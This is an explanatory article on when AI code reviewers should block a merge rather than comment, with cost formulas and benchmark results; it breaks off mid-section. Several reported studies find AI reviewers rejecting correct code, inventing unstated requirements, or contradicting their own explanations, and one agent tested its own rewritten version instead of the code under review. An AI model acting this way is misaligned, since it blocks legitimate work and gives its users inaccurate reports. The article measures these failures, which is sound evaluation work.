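# When AI code reviewers should block a change rather than merely comment

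## What happens when an automated reviewer blocks a change

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before it becomes part of a program. The author submits the change as a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab). Reviewers used to be colleagues, but now one of them is often an AI system that reads the change and reports the problems it finds. Most of these systems only leave comments, which the author may ignore. Some can block the change, which means it cannot go in until someone fixes the problem, withdraws the objection or overrides it.

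Whether an AI reviewer should be able to block changes has become a pressing question because AI now writes code faster than people can read it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the number of changes landing each day in the main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Claude writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In July, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reported that OpenAI's weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, creating a queue for review. Both companies sell AI coding tools and use them heavily, so an ordinary firm's numbers are probably lower.

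### From submission to merge

A team keeps its code in a repository, which records every version of every file. The program that customers receive comes from one line of versions, usually named main. To change the program, a developer creates a separate line called a branch, edits the files there, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into main.

Suppose a weather dashboard shows the latest temperature and a developer wants it to show the day's average. The pull request displays the change as a diff, in which a plus sign marks each new line and a minus sign each deleted one:

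```diff
+def _mean(values):
+    return sum(values) / len(values)
+
 def daily_report(readings):
     if not readings:
         return "No data"
-    return f"Latest: {readings[-1]}"
+    return f"Average: {_mean(readings)}"
```

As soon as the pull request opens, automated checks build the program, run its tests and look for formatting mistakes. Each check reports a status, green for a pass or red for a failure. This process is called continuous integration, or CI.

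A human colleague reads the diff when there is time. At the network company Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review was often hours, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). GitHub says its AI assistant, Copilot, usually takes less than 30 seconds. Anthropic's reviewer is slower and more expensive, averaging 20 minutes and 15 to 25 dollars per review, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. Several AI agents in this system search the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each for a different class of bug. A further step checks every candidate against what the code actually does and discards the false alarms. The system then posts the remaining findings on the relevant lines, each with a severity.

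Few pull requests go straight through. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) lists the usual obstacles: a check fails, a review arrives with six comments, and someone else's merge creates a conflict. The pull request's author, or an AI agent working for them, edits the branch and pushes the new version, and the checks run again. If the team has enabled the setting, GitHub also cancels earlier approvals because they applied to older code. Once every condition is met, the merge button becomes active. Busy repositories add a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the newest version of main combined with the other queued changes.

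If a condition for merging fails, the merge button stays inactive. In a repository that uses GitHub Code Quality, a service that checks changes against a standard the administrator sets, the author sees a banner reading "Merging is blocked: Code quality findings were detected." GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request* gives two ways to clear the block, fixing the findings or dismissing them. The code stays on its branch and can merge minutes after it is fixed, so a block only delays the change and takes up somebody's attention.

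A merged defect does not always reach customers. Wang says that on the Claude Code team, employees use a new feature first, behind a switch that can quickly turn it off, and the team then releases it to more people in stages.

### How much force a response has

Silence is the weakest response a reviewer can give. It is easy to read as approval but often doesn't mean that. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, flags only P0 and P1 priority issues on GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, so it doesn't comment on less serious bugs. An Anthropic review that crashes or times out also posts no findings.

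The next response is "Comment", one of three decisions a GitHub reviewer can choose from when closing a review. It neither approves the change nor objects to it. Withholding approval is a stronger response if the team requires a certain number of approvals before a merge, but it is still a soft one because another colleague can supply the missing approval.

A reviewer selects "Request changes" to formally record that the author should address the feedback before merging. A failed required check goes further, because the repository's rules make passing that automated test or review a condition of merging, and no number of approvals from colleagues can make up for a failure.

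The responses usually rank in that order of force, but the repository's rules determine what each one does, regardless of the reviewer's wording. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes "Request changes" as "purely informational" unless an administrator has turned on a rule that requires pull requests. With that rule on, a "Request changes" review from someone with write access blocks the merge until the same person approves. A failed check blocks the merge only if it is on the list of required checks.

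Even a minor comment can block a merge, depending on the repository's settings. One option in GitHub's *About protected branches* prevents merging until someone has marked all comments as resolved, so a quibble about a variable name can hold up the whole change. A required check that never reports also blocks the merge, because GitHub needs each required check to have the status successful, skipped or neutral. In a repository without these rules, even a comment warning that the change will destroy the database may not stop the merge. By default, the rules do not apply to administrators.

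The check from Anthropic's AI reviewer always ends with a neutral status, however many serious bugs the review has found, so faulty changes would still go through even if an administrator made the check required. Anthropic attaches a machine-readable count of findings by severity to each check, and a team that wants to block changes can add a short script to its own CI that fails whenever the count of serious findings is above zero. The team is then responsible for the threshold.

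### What current products do

Companies that sell AI reviewers have mostly settled on having them comment. Anthropic's product labels each finding Important, Nit (a minor issue) or Pre-existing (a bug that was there before), and leaves approving and blocking to others. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that Anthropic's newer suite, Claude Ship, launched in beta in November and does approve changes, following a policy.

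Copilot has moved the same way. By default it leaves a "Comment" review, with each comment marked High, Medium or Low. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let it submit approvals that count toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't count as an approval. GitHub describes no option for Copilot to request changes, so Copilot can hold a change back only by withholding an approval that a person could give instead. If a missed bug does more harm than a delay, the power to approve changes is riskier to grant first than the power to block them. A few days before adding the approval feature, GitHub (2026)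 extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests that bots write, so one AI system can review another's work before any person looks at it.

OpenAI does not give Codex an enforcing role. Srikanth calls it "still an additional reviewer" and leaves hard enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* now lists a Security Review separate from the general one. OpenAI may be stricter with its own code, based on a New Stack headline that Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) relayed in September.

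The error-monitoring company Sentry also reports findings as comments with a neutral check. Sentry's *Code Review* advises teams to keep that check optional, partly because an outage at Sentry would otherwise stop merges. Sentry is withdrawing the code review product on 8 December 2026.

GitHub Code Quality, by contrast, blocks a merge when any finding meets or exceeds a minimum severity set by the administrator. This gate is separate from Copilot. When the service became generally available in July 2026, turning it on also added Copilot as a reviewer, but GitHub (2026) reversed this in August after users objected that adding a reviewer should be their own choice.

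The AI reviewers with the most authority are those that companies run on their own code. Cloudflare's system, which has handled tens of thousands of merge requests, uses up to seven specialised agents to review a change and a coordinating agent to weigh their findings. It approves clean changes and blocks those with critical problems. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, an open finding from either the general AI review or a separate security review blocks the merge, although the reviewer Anthropic sells does not block on its findings.

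| Reviewer | Response to a finding | Power over the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Code Review | Comments, neutral check | None, unless the team builds its own gate |
| GitHub: Copilot | "Comment" review | Can approve if an administrator allows it |
| OpenAI: Codex | Standard review, P0 and P1 issues only | No enforcing role |
| Sentry: Code Review (ends 8 December 2026) | Comments, neutral check | None on findings; Sentry advises an optional check |
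| GitHub: Code Quality gate | Comments marked Error, Warning or Note | Blocks at or above a chosen severity |
| Cloudflare: in-house reviewer | One structured review comment | Approves and blocks |
| Wang: Claude Code team's reviewers | Findings ranked by severity | Open findings block |

A likely reason for the gap is that an in-house team can monitor the effects of its blocks, while a vendor has to pick one default for thousands of repositories it knows little about. The Claude Code team tracks how often it has to revert a merged change and how often something breaks, and treats a rise in either as a sign that it has cut human review too far. From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, but the team also used tests, human approval for riskier changes and staged release,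 so we can't tell from these figures how much blocking contributed.

### False blocks and missed defects

A reviewer that can block changes can be wrong in two ways, and the weather dashboard shows one of them. The new function `_mean` divides by the number of values, so an empty list would crash it. But `daily_report`, the program's only caller of `_mean`, already returns "No data" when the list is empty, so the crash cannot happen. If an AI reviewer blocked the change over this, it would be a false block, meaning a block on a change that had no defect worth stopping it for. The same finding would do little harm as a comment, and might help if someone later calls `_mean` from elsewhere. Cloudflare's first experiments, with a simple prompt and a single model, produced many findings of this kind, including advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

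The opposite error is the missed defect, a real fault that the reviewer lets through. Srikanth illustrates one with a tidy-up of a single line in Codex's own code:

```diff
-RawResponseItemCompleted => "rawResponseItem/completed"
+RawResponseItemCompleted => "rawResponseItem/done"
```

The rename compiles and looks like routine cleanup, but another OpenAI service, Codex Cloud, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A reviewer can't see this dependency in the diff, so the Codex team described it in the instructions its AI reviewer reads.

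False blocks lower a reviewer's precision, which is the share of its findings or blocks that are right. Missed defects lower its recall, which is the share of real defects it finds. A reviewer that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless, so either number means little without the other. In OpenAI's main test of repository-specific instructions, for example, Codex's recall on planted rule violations was 98 percent with the instructions and 58.3 percent without them. The test suite also contained safe changes, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for them and only warns that broad instructions "could easily create noise".

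Precision also depends on something outside the reviewer, namely prevalence: the share of changes under review that contain a defect of the kind in question. Write *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of an automated reviewer's blocks that are correct depends on how common defects are in the changes it reviews. An imaginary reviewer might block 80 percent of changes with serious defects and wrongly block 5 percent of sound ones. On a team where one change in ten has a serious defect, 1,000 pull requests would include 100 bad changes, of which it would block 80, and 900 good ones, of which it would block 45, so 64 percent of its blocks would be correct. On a more careful team, where one change in a hundred has such a defect, it would block 8 of the 10 bad changes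 and about 50 of the 990 good ones. Only roughly 14 percent of its blocks would be correct, and that team's engineers would find about six blocks in seven to be mistaken.

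## The probability of a defect at which blocking pays

An engineer who sees six mistaken blocks in seven will probably want to switch the tool off. The six wasted hours are justified if the seventh block saved the customer database, but not if it only straightened a label. To choose between a block and a comment, a team has to weigh how likely a finding is to be right and how much harm would come from blocking a sound change or letting a defect through.

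### OpenAI's rule for comments

OpenAI has published a rule of this sort for comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how the company trained Codex to review code. They want it to post the findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

P(correct) is the chance that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. The cost saved is the harm the defect would have done if nobody had pointed it out. The cost of human verification is the effort of reading the finding and checking it, which is needed whether the finding is right or wrong. A false alarm does further damage if the author makes a needless edit or stops trusting the tool.

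Suppose a reviewer is 30 percent sure of a bug, and a comment would save $250 if the bug is real. Checking the comment takes $10 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm costs another $10. The comment is worth $75 − $10 − $7, or $58, so the reviewer should post it. A correct comment about a $5 typo loses $5, because checking it still takes $10 of the engineer's time. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a personal research notebook.

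The same rule can justify very different settings. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it tolerates over-sensitive automated checks, presumably because no engineer has to read their false alarms. For the reviewer that developers use, OpenAI gave up some recall to gain precision because, as Trębacz and colleagues explain, people will bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

### From commenting to blocking

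OpenAI's rule does not cover blocking. The extension below is new and is not OpenAI's. It starts from a finding that is worth posting and asks whether the finding should also stop the merge. Let *p* be the chance that the finding is right (in the precision formula above, the same letter stood for prevalence). The other quantities are:

- *L*, the cost of an escaped defect, meaning one that the team merges without fixing;
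- *a* and *b*, the chances that the author fixes a real defect after a comment and after a block;
- *D*, the cost of the delay when the block is warranted;
- *F*, the cost of a false block, over and above the cost of a false comment.

If the finding is right, blocking raises the chance of a fix from *a* to *b*. That saves (*b* − *a*)*L* on average and costs *D*. If the finding is wrong, blocking costs *F*. Blocking therefore beats commenting when *p*((*b* − *a*)*L* − *D*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

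*p* > *F* / (*F* + (*b* − *a*)*L* − *D*),

provided (*b* − *a*)*L* exceeds *D*. Otherwise even a finding that is certainly right doesn't deserve a block, because the delay costs at least as much as the extra fixes save.

The time spent verifying a finding cancels out because the author should check it whether the reviewer blocks the change or only comments. In practice, some authors would ignore a comment but have to deal with a block, and the extra time they spend should be counted in *D* or *F*.

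If authors ignored every comment, obeyed every block and lost nothing to delay, the threshold would fall to *F* / (*F* + *L*). This is the textbook rule for a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty, and *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI reviewers. Under this rule, a team that considers accepting a bad patch ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one should reject once the risk of a defect reaches one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The longer formula always gives a higher threshold, because some defects get fixed after a comment and some remain after a block.

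Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.9, *F* is $150 and *D* is $50. The value of *a* is close to the rate at OpenAI, where authors answer 52.7 percent of comments with a code change. Some of those comments are wrong, so the rate for correct ones is probably higher. If an engineer's hour costs $100, the value of *F* means that a false block wastes an hour and a half. That is a lot for one mistake, given that *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an average of about 60 minutes for the time Google developers spend actively shepherding a change from submission to merge.

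| Cost of an escaped defect | Threshold if *b* = 0.9 | Threshold if *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| $2,000 | 16.7% | 50% |
| $500 | 50% | Never pays |
| $125 | Never pays | Never pays |

For a $20,000 defect, the extra fixes are worth 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,000, so the threshold is 150 / (150 + 8,000 − 50), about 1.9 percent. Blocking would still pay if the reviewer were wrong 49 times in 50. For a $500 defect, the threshold is 50 percent, so the finding has to be more likely right than wrong. For a $125 defect, the extra fixes are worth $50, which only covers the cost of the delay, so blocking doesn't pay even if the finding is certain to be right.

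The low figure at the top of the table has a precedent in research on defect prediction, an older technique in which a statistical model predicts where a program's bugs are. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) modelled the technique's finances and found that a team could sometimes make a profit even with low precision.

The right-hand column shows the thresholds for a team that has got used to overriding blocks, so a block leads to a fix only 60 percent of the time. Because a block then achieves little more than a comment would, the threshold for the $20,000 defect rises to about 7.1 percent, and blocking on $500 defects never pays.

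### How common the defects are

A reviewer's precision falls as faulty changes become rarer, so blocking the changes it rejects can be worthwhile on one team and not on another. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of faulty changes, wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound ones, and blocks every change it rejects. It reviews 1,000 changes from each of two teams, one where 10 percent of changes are faulty and a more careful one where 2 percent are.

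Using the assumed costs above, with *b* at 0.9, these are the gains from blocking instead of commenting:

| Prevalence | Right blocks | False blocks | Net gain with $500 defects | Net gain with $20,000 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | $0 | $702,000 |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | −$12,000 | $128,400 |

The careful team with expensive defects benefits a lot from a reviewer even when about five in six of its blocks are false. The team's engineers may disagree, since they see the false blocks every week but never see the outages they avoided. Blocking with this reviewer pays if more than about one change in 480 contains a $20,000 defect. For $500 defects, the threshold is one change in ten.

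A team can also do better by blocking on only some of the findings. Suppose each defect costs $2,000, so the threshold is 16.7 percent and the 116 blocks at 2 percent prevalence lose slightly more than they save. If the reviewer is confident about 40 of them and 15 of those are right, blocking on these 40 gains $7,500. Blocking on the other 76, of which 3 are right, loses $8,700, so those should be comments. The formula applies to each finding, and a team that looks only at the tool's overall precision can miss a group of findings well worth blocking on.

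Measured error rates show the same pattern. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six models on short Python and Java programs and projected the results for different shares of faulty programs. With a prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix, 34.7 percent of rejections would be of correct code if 10 percent of programs were faulty, but only 12.1 percent if 30 percent were. If the same error rates held when only 2 percent of programs were faulty, about three in four rejections would be mistaken.

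How common defects are depends greatly on what counts as one. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), stronger tests rejected 16.7 percent of AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, that had passed a benchmark's tests. Severe incidents are much rarer. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company, under the pseudonym FAANGCompany, where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day and only a small fraction cause an outage. The company used to block every change during the holiday season. This lowered the risk but reduced productivity so much that the company has recently moved to a system that adjusts to the risk.

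Meta ranks changes with a machine-learned Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely each one is to cause an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using the score to flag 10 percent of changes and catch 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an incident. Among 10,000 changes, the score would flag 1,000, including 6 of the 10 that cause incidents, a precision of 0.6 percent. With the costs assumed above, blocking all the flagged changes would pay only if an incident cost more than about $62,000. A serious outage at a company of Meta's size could easily cost more than that, but one at a small firm might not.

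Meta has also moved its threshold as the cost of an outage changed. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the score, which the company used to block the riskiest 5 percent of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to repair damage. In periods of heavy use, such as around Black Friday, it blocked the riskiest 50 percent. On past data, the model then in production caught 18.7 percent of severe faults at the 5 percent setting and 84.6 percent at the 50 percent setting. The stricter setting makes sense only while an outage is unusually expensive, because it blocks ten times as many changes to catch four and a half times as many severe faults, and each block is less than half as likely to be right.

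### Ignored comments and bypassed blocks

The usual argument for having AI reviewers only comment is that false alarms teach people to ignore or work around the tool. In the formula, this lowers *b*, and the resulting loss can far exceed the cost of the engineers' time. Suppose the 98 false blocks made the team with 2 percent prevalence and $20,000 defects more likely to override, so that *b* fell from 0.9 to 0.6. The lost fixes on the 18 correctly blocked changes would cost $108,000, or about $1,100 per false block, seven times the direct cost of $150. A team that counts only the engineers' wasted hours could therefore set its blocking threshold far too low.

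But false alarms can make people ignore comments too. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. One interviewee expected people to ignore the company's review bot because its first versions had been "super noisy". If false alarms lower the response to comments, *a*, from 0.5 to 0.3 and leave the response to blocks, *b*, unchanged, the threshold for a $500 defect falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, which makes blocking more attractive. False alarms therefore favor comment-only review if they reduce people's response to blocks faster than their response to comments. This seems likely where anyone can override a block with one click, and less likely where an override needs a second person.

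The opposite argument, that comments go unread, is about *a*. *Putting an AI Reviewer in the Merge Gate* (2026), a developer's blog post, calls advisory comments "mostly theater" and says a team learns to scroll past them within a couple of weeks. The developer made every finding open a discussion thread that somebody must resolve before the merge, either by fixing the problem or by dismissing it with a reason.

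If comments really are that useless, and *a* is 0.1, the threshold falls to 30 percent for a $500 defect and below 1 percent for a $20,000 one. Even then, blocking never pays for defects that cost less than about $63, so ignored comments are a poor reason to block on every finding. One advantage of the blog post's arrangement is that a written dismissal may take only a few minutes. If that cut *F* to $15, the original 50 percent threshold for a $500 defect would drop to about 9 percent. But an author can dismiss a correct finding just as quickly, which lowers *b*.

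Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that neglect of AI comments is real but not total. Among respondents, 45 percent said that at least half the time, code authors did not engage with AI comments. Only 4 percent said they mostly ignored the AI comments on changes they reviewed, and 89 percent had checked whether such comments were valid. People rate themselves more favorably than their colleagues in surveys, and the 45 percent figure describes authors while the 4 percent figure describes reviewers, but the answers still don't fit a workplace where everyone ignores AI comments.

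The decision to block is easier for expensive defects. Even if blocking raises the chance of a fix by only ten percentage points, it is justified for a $20,000 defect once the probability of the defect reaches about 7 percent. For defects that cost a few hundred dollars or less, the decision depends on the difference between *b* and *a*, and a team that hasn't measured that difference is better off starting with comments.

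### Estimating the numbers

The cost of an escaped defect is hard to estimate because a few defects account for most of the total. If 99 bugs in 100 cost $300 and the last one costs $100,000, the average is about $1,300. The threshold is 68 percent using the typical bug and 24 percent using the average. The average is the right one to use unless the reviewer can tell the two kinds of bug apart, but it is hard to measure because a team may go years without seeing the expensive kind. *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (2021) found a similar imbalance in defect prediction, where relatively few parts of a program drive most of the costs, and called for better evidence on what defects cost. Safeguards after the merge also affect *L*, which is smaller for a feature behind a switch that staff can turn off in seconds than for the same feature released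 to everyone.

The time lost to a false block is also hard to estimate, because checking a finding can take a few seconds or most of a morning. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls several times thinking a comment was wrong, then finding after an hour's digging that Codex was right. Very experienced engineers whom OpenAI had hired to grade such comments also struggled to judge code they did not maintain. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 28 percent of respondents found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time.

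Worse, a convincing false alarm can lead an author to break working code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described people introducing problems by following comments that made superficial sense. A reader commenting at LWN (2026), a Linux news site, had the same worry about Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. The code would get worse, the reader argued, if Sashiko caught half the bugs but led developers to add twice as many. That case was hypothetical, but Farrag's experiment measured part of the risk. Of 121 fixes that the models proposed for correct programs, 35 (28.9 percent) failed the tests or did not run. A project with good tests would catch many such edits before the merge, but with more delay.

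If one false block in fifty led to a new $20,000 defect that a comment would not have caused, *F* would rise from $150 to $550, and the threshold for blocking on a $20,000 defect would rise from 1.9 to about 6.5 percent. A false finding is sometimes useful, as the warning about `_mean` in the weather dashboard might be, and this offsets a small part of the cost.

A team can measure the difference between *b* and *a* for itself. It could randomly turn half of its serious findings into blocks, leave the rest as comments, and count how many of the real defects get fixed in each group. Comparing past blocks with past comments would mislead, because teams tend to block on the worst bugs, which authors are more willing to fix anyway.

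The remaining quantity is *p*, and even its past values depend on who decides what was a real defect. Farrag's figure for mistaken rejections fell from 59.2 percent to 34.7 percent after a closer check found bugs in many programs that had been labelled correct. Shen and colleagues concluded that for 32 of their 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked.

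A reviewer's stated probability of a defect can also shift with how bad it is told each kind of error would be. Kudum and colleagues tested this with four AI reviewers and 720 patches. They gave each reviewer the same patch and evidence twice, once with the two errors described as equally bad and once with accepting a bad patch described as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. This difference should affect the decision but not the estimated risk. The stated risk moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in either direction. Much of that was noise, since the answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. The shift beyond the noise was 2 to 7 points, and it was clear for three of the four reviewers. One model, from Mistral, seemed to take its estimate from the instructions. In one set of 80 cases, it gave the exact threshold printed in the prompt 37 times, and it never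 gave that number when the prompt left it out.

When the prompt weighted one kind of error ten times as heavily as the other, all four reviewers' verdicts led to greater losses under that weighting than rejecting every patch would have. When ordinary code applied the ten-to-one rule to the probabilities from the equal-weight prompt, every reviewer's losses fell. Kudum and colleagues therefore recommend that the model estimate the risk without seeing the weights and that a short program then apply the threshold.

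This makes it easy to change how heavily each error is weighted, but it doesn't help a weak reviewer tell good patches from faulty ones. When both errors were weighted equally, Kudum and colleagues' version of this system accepted 58 to 68 percent of patches, depending on the reviewer. When accepting a faulty patch was weighted ten times as heavily as blocking a good one, it accepted none. Half the patches in the test were faulty by design, so most started with a defect probability far above the 9 percent threshold, and the reviewers' evidence was too weak to bring any of them below it.

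## How often AI reviewers reject correct code and pass faulty code

A blocking threshold is only useful if the reviewer can tell correct code from faulty code. Researchers measure this with code whose correctness they already know. The simplest test uses pairs of short programs written to the same requirement, one correct and one buggy. The reviewer sees one program at a time and judges whether it meets the requirement. Rejecting a correct program is a false rejection, and accepting a buggy one is a missed defect. Current models miss very few bugs in these programs but far more in real repositories. Some also reject many of the correct short programs.

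### Short programs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on 737 pairs from three public collections of small Python tasks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral Small. None could run the code. Each model judged every program under three prompts. The shortest called for only a yes or no, the next also called for an explanation, and the longest added a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

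The models rejected a great deal of correct code, and more of it when the prompt asked for more. With the verdict-only prompt, the average false rejection rate was 41.9 percent. With the explain-and-fix prompt it was 60.7 percent. GPT-4o changed the most, going from 26.2 to 73.2 percent on HumanEval and from 35.9 to 87.9 percent on MBPP. Missed defects fell, but only from 11.5 to 7.9 percent on average. (Jin and Chen count correct code as the positive class, so the "false negatives" in their paper are false rejections, not missed bugs.)

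For most teams, requiring an AI reviewer to explain its verdicts adds too many false rejections to justify the extra bugs it catches. On MBPP, GPT-4o caught all 19 defects it had previously missed when asked to explain its verdicts, but it also rejected 267 more correct programs. Half the programs in the test were buggy. If only one in ten were, the same error rates would mean about 126 extra false rejections for each extra bug caught. The effect varied by model. Gemini's false rejections on HumanEval rose only from 25.6 to 34.1 percent, while Mistral's fell slightly but its missed defects doubled.

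Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main reason given. In nearly half (48.2 percent), the reviewer claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1 percent it relied on a requirement that the task never stated, in 13.2 percent it alleged a boundary mistake such as `<` where `<=` belonged, and in 11.7 percent it misread the requirement. The rest included unlikely edge cases and imagined runtime errors, like the weather dashboard crash. Complaints about speed or style were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would not have helped much.

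Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen found 61 such contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, and in 93 percent of them it rejected code that it described as fine in its explanation. A gate that uses only the verdict would block all of that code. Gemini mostly did the opposite, accepting programs while listing faults in them.

### Errors in the answer key

Farrag repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, mostly the cheaper ones in their families, and then checked the labels marking which programs were correct. Some of the rejected programs had been labelled correct but were wrong.

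The worst fault was in MBPP. Its released tests sat inside a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. MBPP's 533 pairs also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so eight "correct" programs that failed stronger tests counted against the reviewers 46 times. Some supposedly buggy programs differed from the correct version only in indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. A reviewer that followed the prompt and accepted one of these was marked as missing a defect.

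Farrag corrected the labels in two stages. In the audit, he ran each program against the strongest public tests available, removed programs whose label disagreed with the result, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. This left 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. In the adjudication, he compared disputed programs with their written requirements and looked for inputs that would break them. One faulty program had passed the audit with the label "correct". Its task was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

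| Models and labels | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, explain and fix | Missed defects, verdict only | Missed defects, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

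Labels played no part in the biggest drop, which is between the first two rows. The models, settings and system prompts all changed between the studies, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from better models, though I doubt it was a small part.

The last two rows show why the share of rejections that were mistaken fell from 59.2 to 34.7 percent. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are buggy. With the explain-and-fix prompt, the models reject about 9.9 of the buggy programs under either set of labels. They also reject about 14.4 of the 90 correct programs under the audited labels, but only 5.3 under the adjudicated labels. Of the 424 programs that passed the audit as correct, 135 had been rejected by at least one model, and 77 of those 135 turned out to have a real defect.

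The adjudicated figure may make the models look slightly better than they are, because Farrag searched hardest for defects in the programs they had rejected. Also, 29 of the defective programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as when an integer grows too large to store, and many teams would not block a merge for that. If these programs count as correct, the false rejection rate is 8.7 percent and about 44 percent of rejections are mistaken. An estimate of 35 to 44 percent for the share of mistaken rejections is probably fairer than 59 percent.

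Error rates also vary widely between models. On the audited labels with the verdict-only prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9 percent of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8 percent. Paying for a stronger model can help a lot. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8 percent and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6 percent. But OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra with permission to execute code, rejected 18.2 percent of the HumanEval programs labelled correct, though it missed no bugs. When it ran anything, it almost always ran its own rewritten version instead of the program under review.

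After adjudication, asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the false rejection rate by about 2.2 percentage points. But 93.1 percent of the fixes for buggy programs passed the task's tests, and model judges found that 99.5 percent of the explanations identified the planted bug. Accepting the extra false rejections seems worthwhile when a reviewer blocks changes, since an author can hardly clear a block that comes without a reason. A team could also ask for only a verdict first and request an explanation after a rejection, but nobody has yet tested whether this keeps the lower error rate.

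### Reversing a mistaken rejection

Jin and Chen proposed a filter that uses the reviewer's fix as evidence. When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs generated by GPT-4o. The filter changes the rejection to an acceptance if the two versions behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original passes. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the reviewer may judge again, up to twice.

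In the original study, this cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8 to 16.3 percent on HumanEval and from 69.0 to 28.9 percent on MBPP, with a small rise in missed defects. In Farrag's rerun, it reversed only 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, but many of the other rejections were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the original program gave different outputs for some input, and in 64 of these the requirement allowed that input. Among those 64, the requirement supported the fix's output in 57 cases and the original program's in two.

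The filter depends on good tests. When the MBPP tests never ran, it overturned 19 correct rejections of buggy programs, compared with 11 when the tests worked. A pull request that adds new behaviour may have no tests for it.

A cheaper option is to ask the same model again. Of 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs that Farrag's models happened to judge twice, 28 became acceptances the second time. A rule that blocks only when two reviews agree might therefore remove about one false rejection in six, but not the rest, which the model makes consistently. It would probably lose few correct rejections, because only 2.6 percent of all repeated verdicts changed, but Farrag did not test such a rule.

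### Hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same imbalance in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of circuit modules, one correct and one buggy, with the same specification. In 97 pairs the bug is a real mistake by a code-writing model, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted it. A simulator confirmed that every module was labeled correctly. Twelve models each judged one module at a time, without running it.

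Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, but false rejection rates ranged from 1.8 to 58.8 percent. Together, the twelve models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. They rejected correct code for reasons similar to those Jin and Chen list: they misapplied language rules, invented requirements about timing or reset style, and objected to legal but newer syntax.

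Under the default prompt, the model had to give its verdict before its reason. Mahmud then tried a version that reversed the order and told the model to trace the circuit step by step before deciding.

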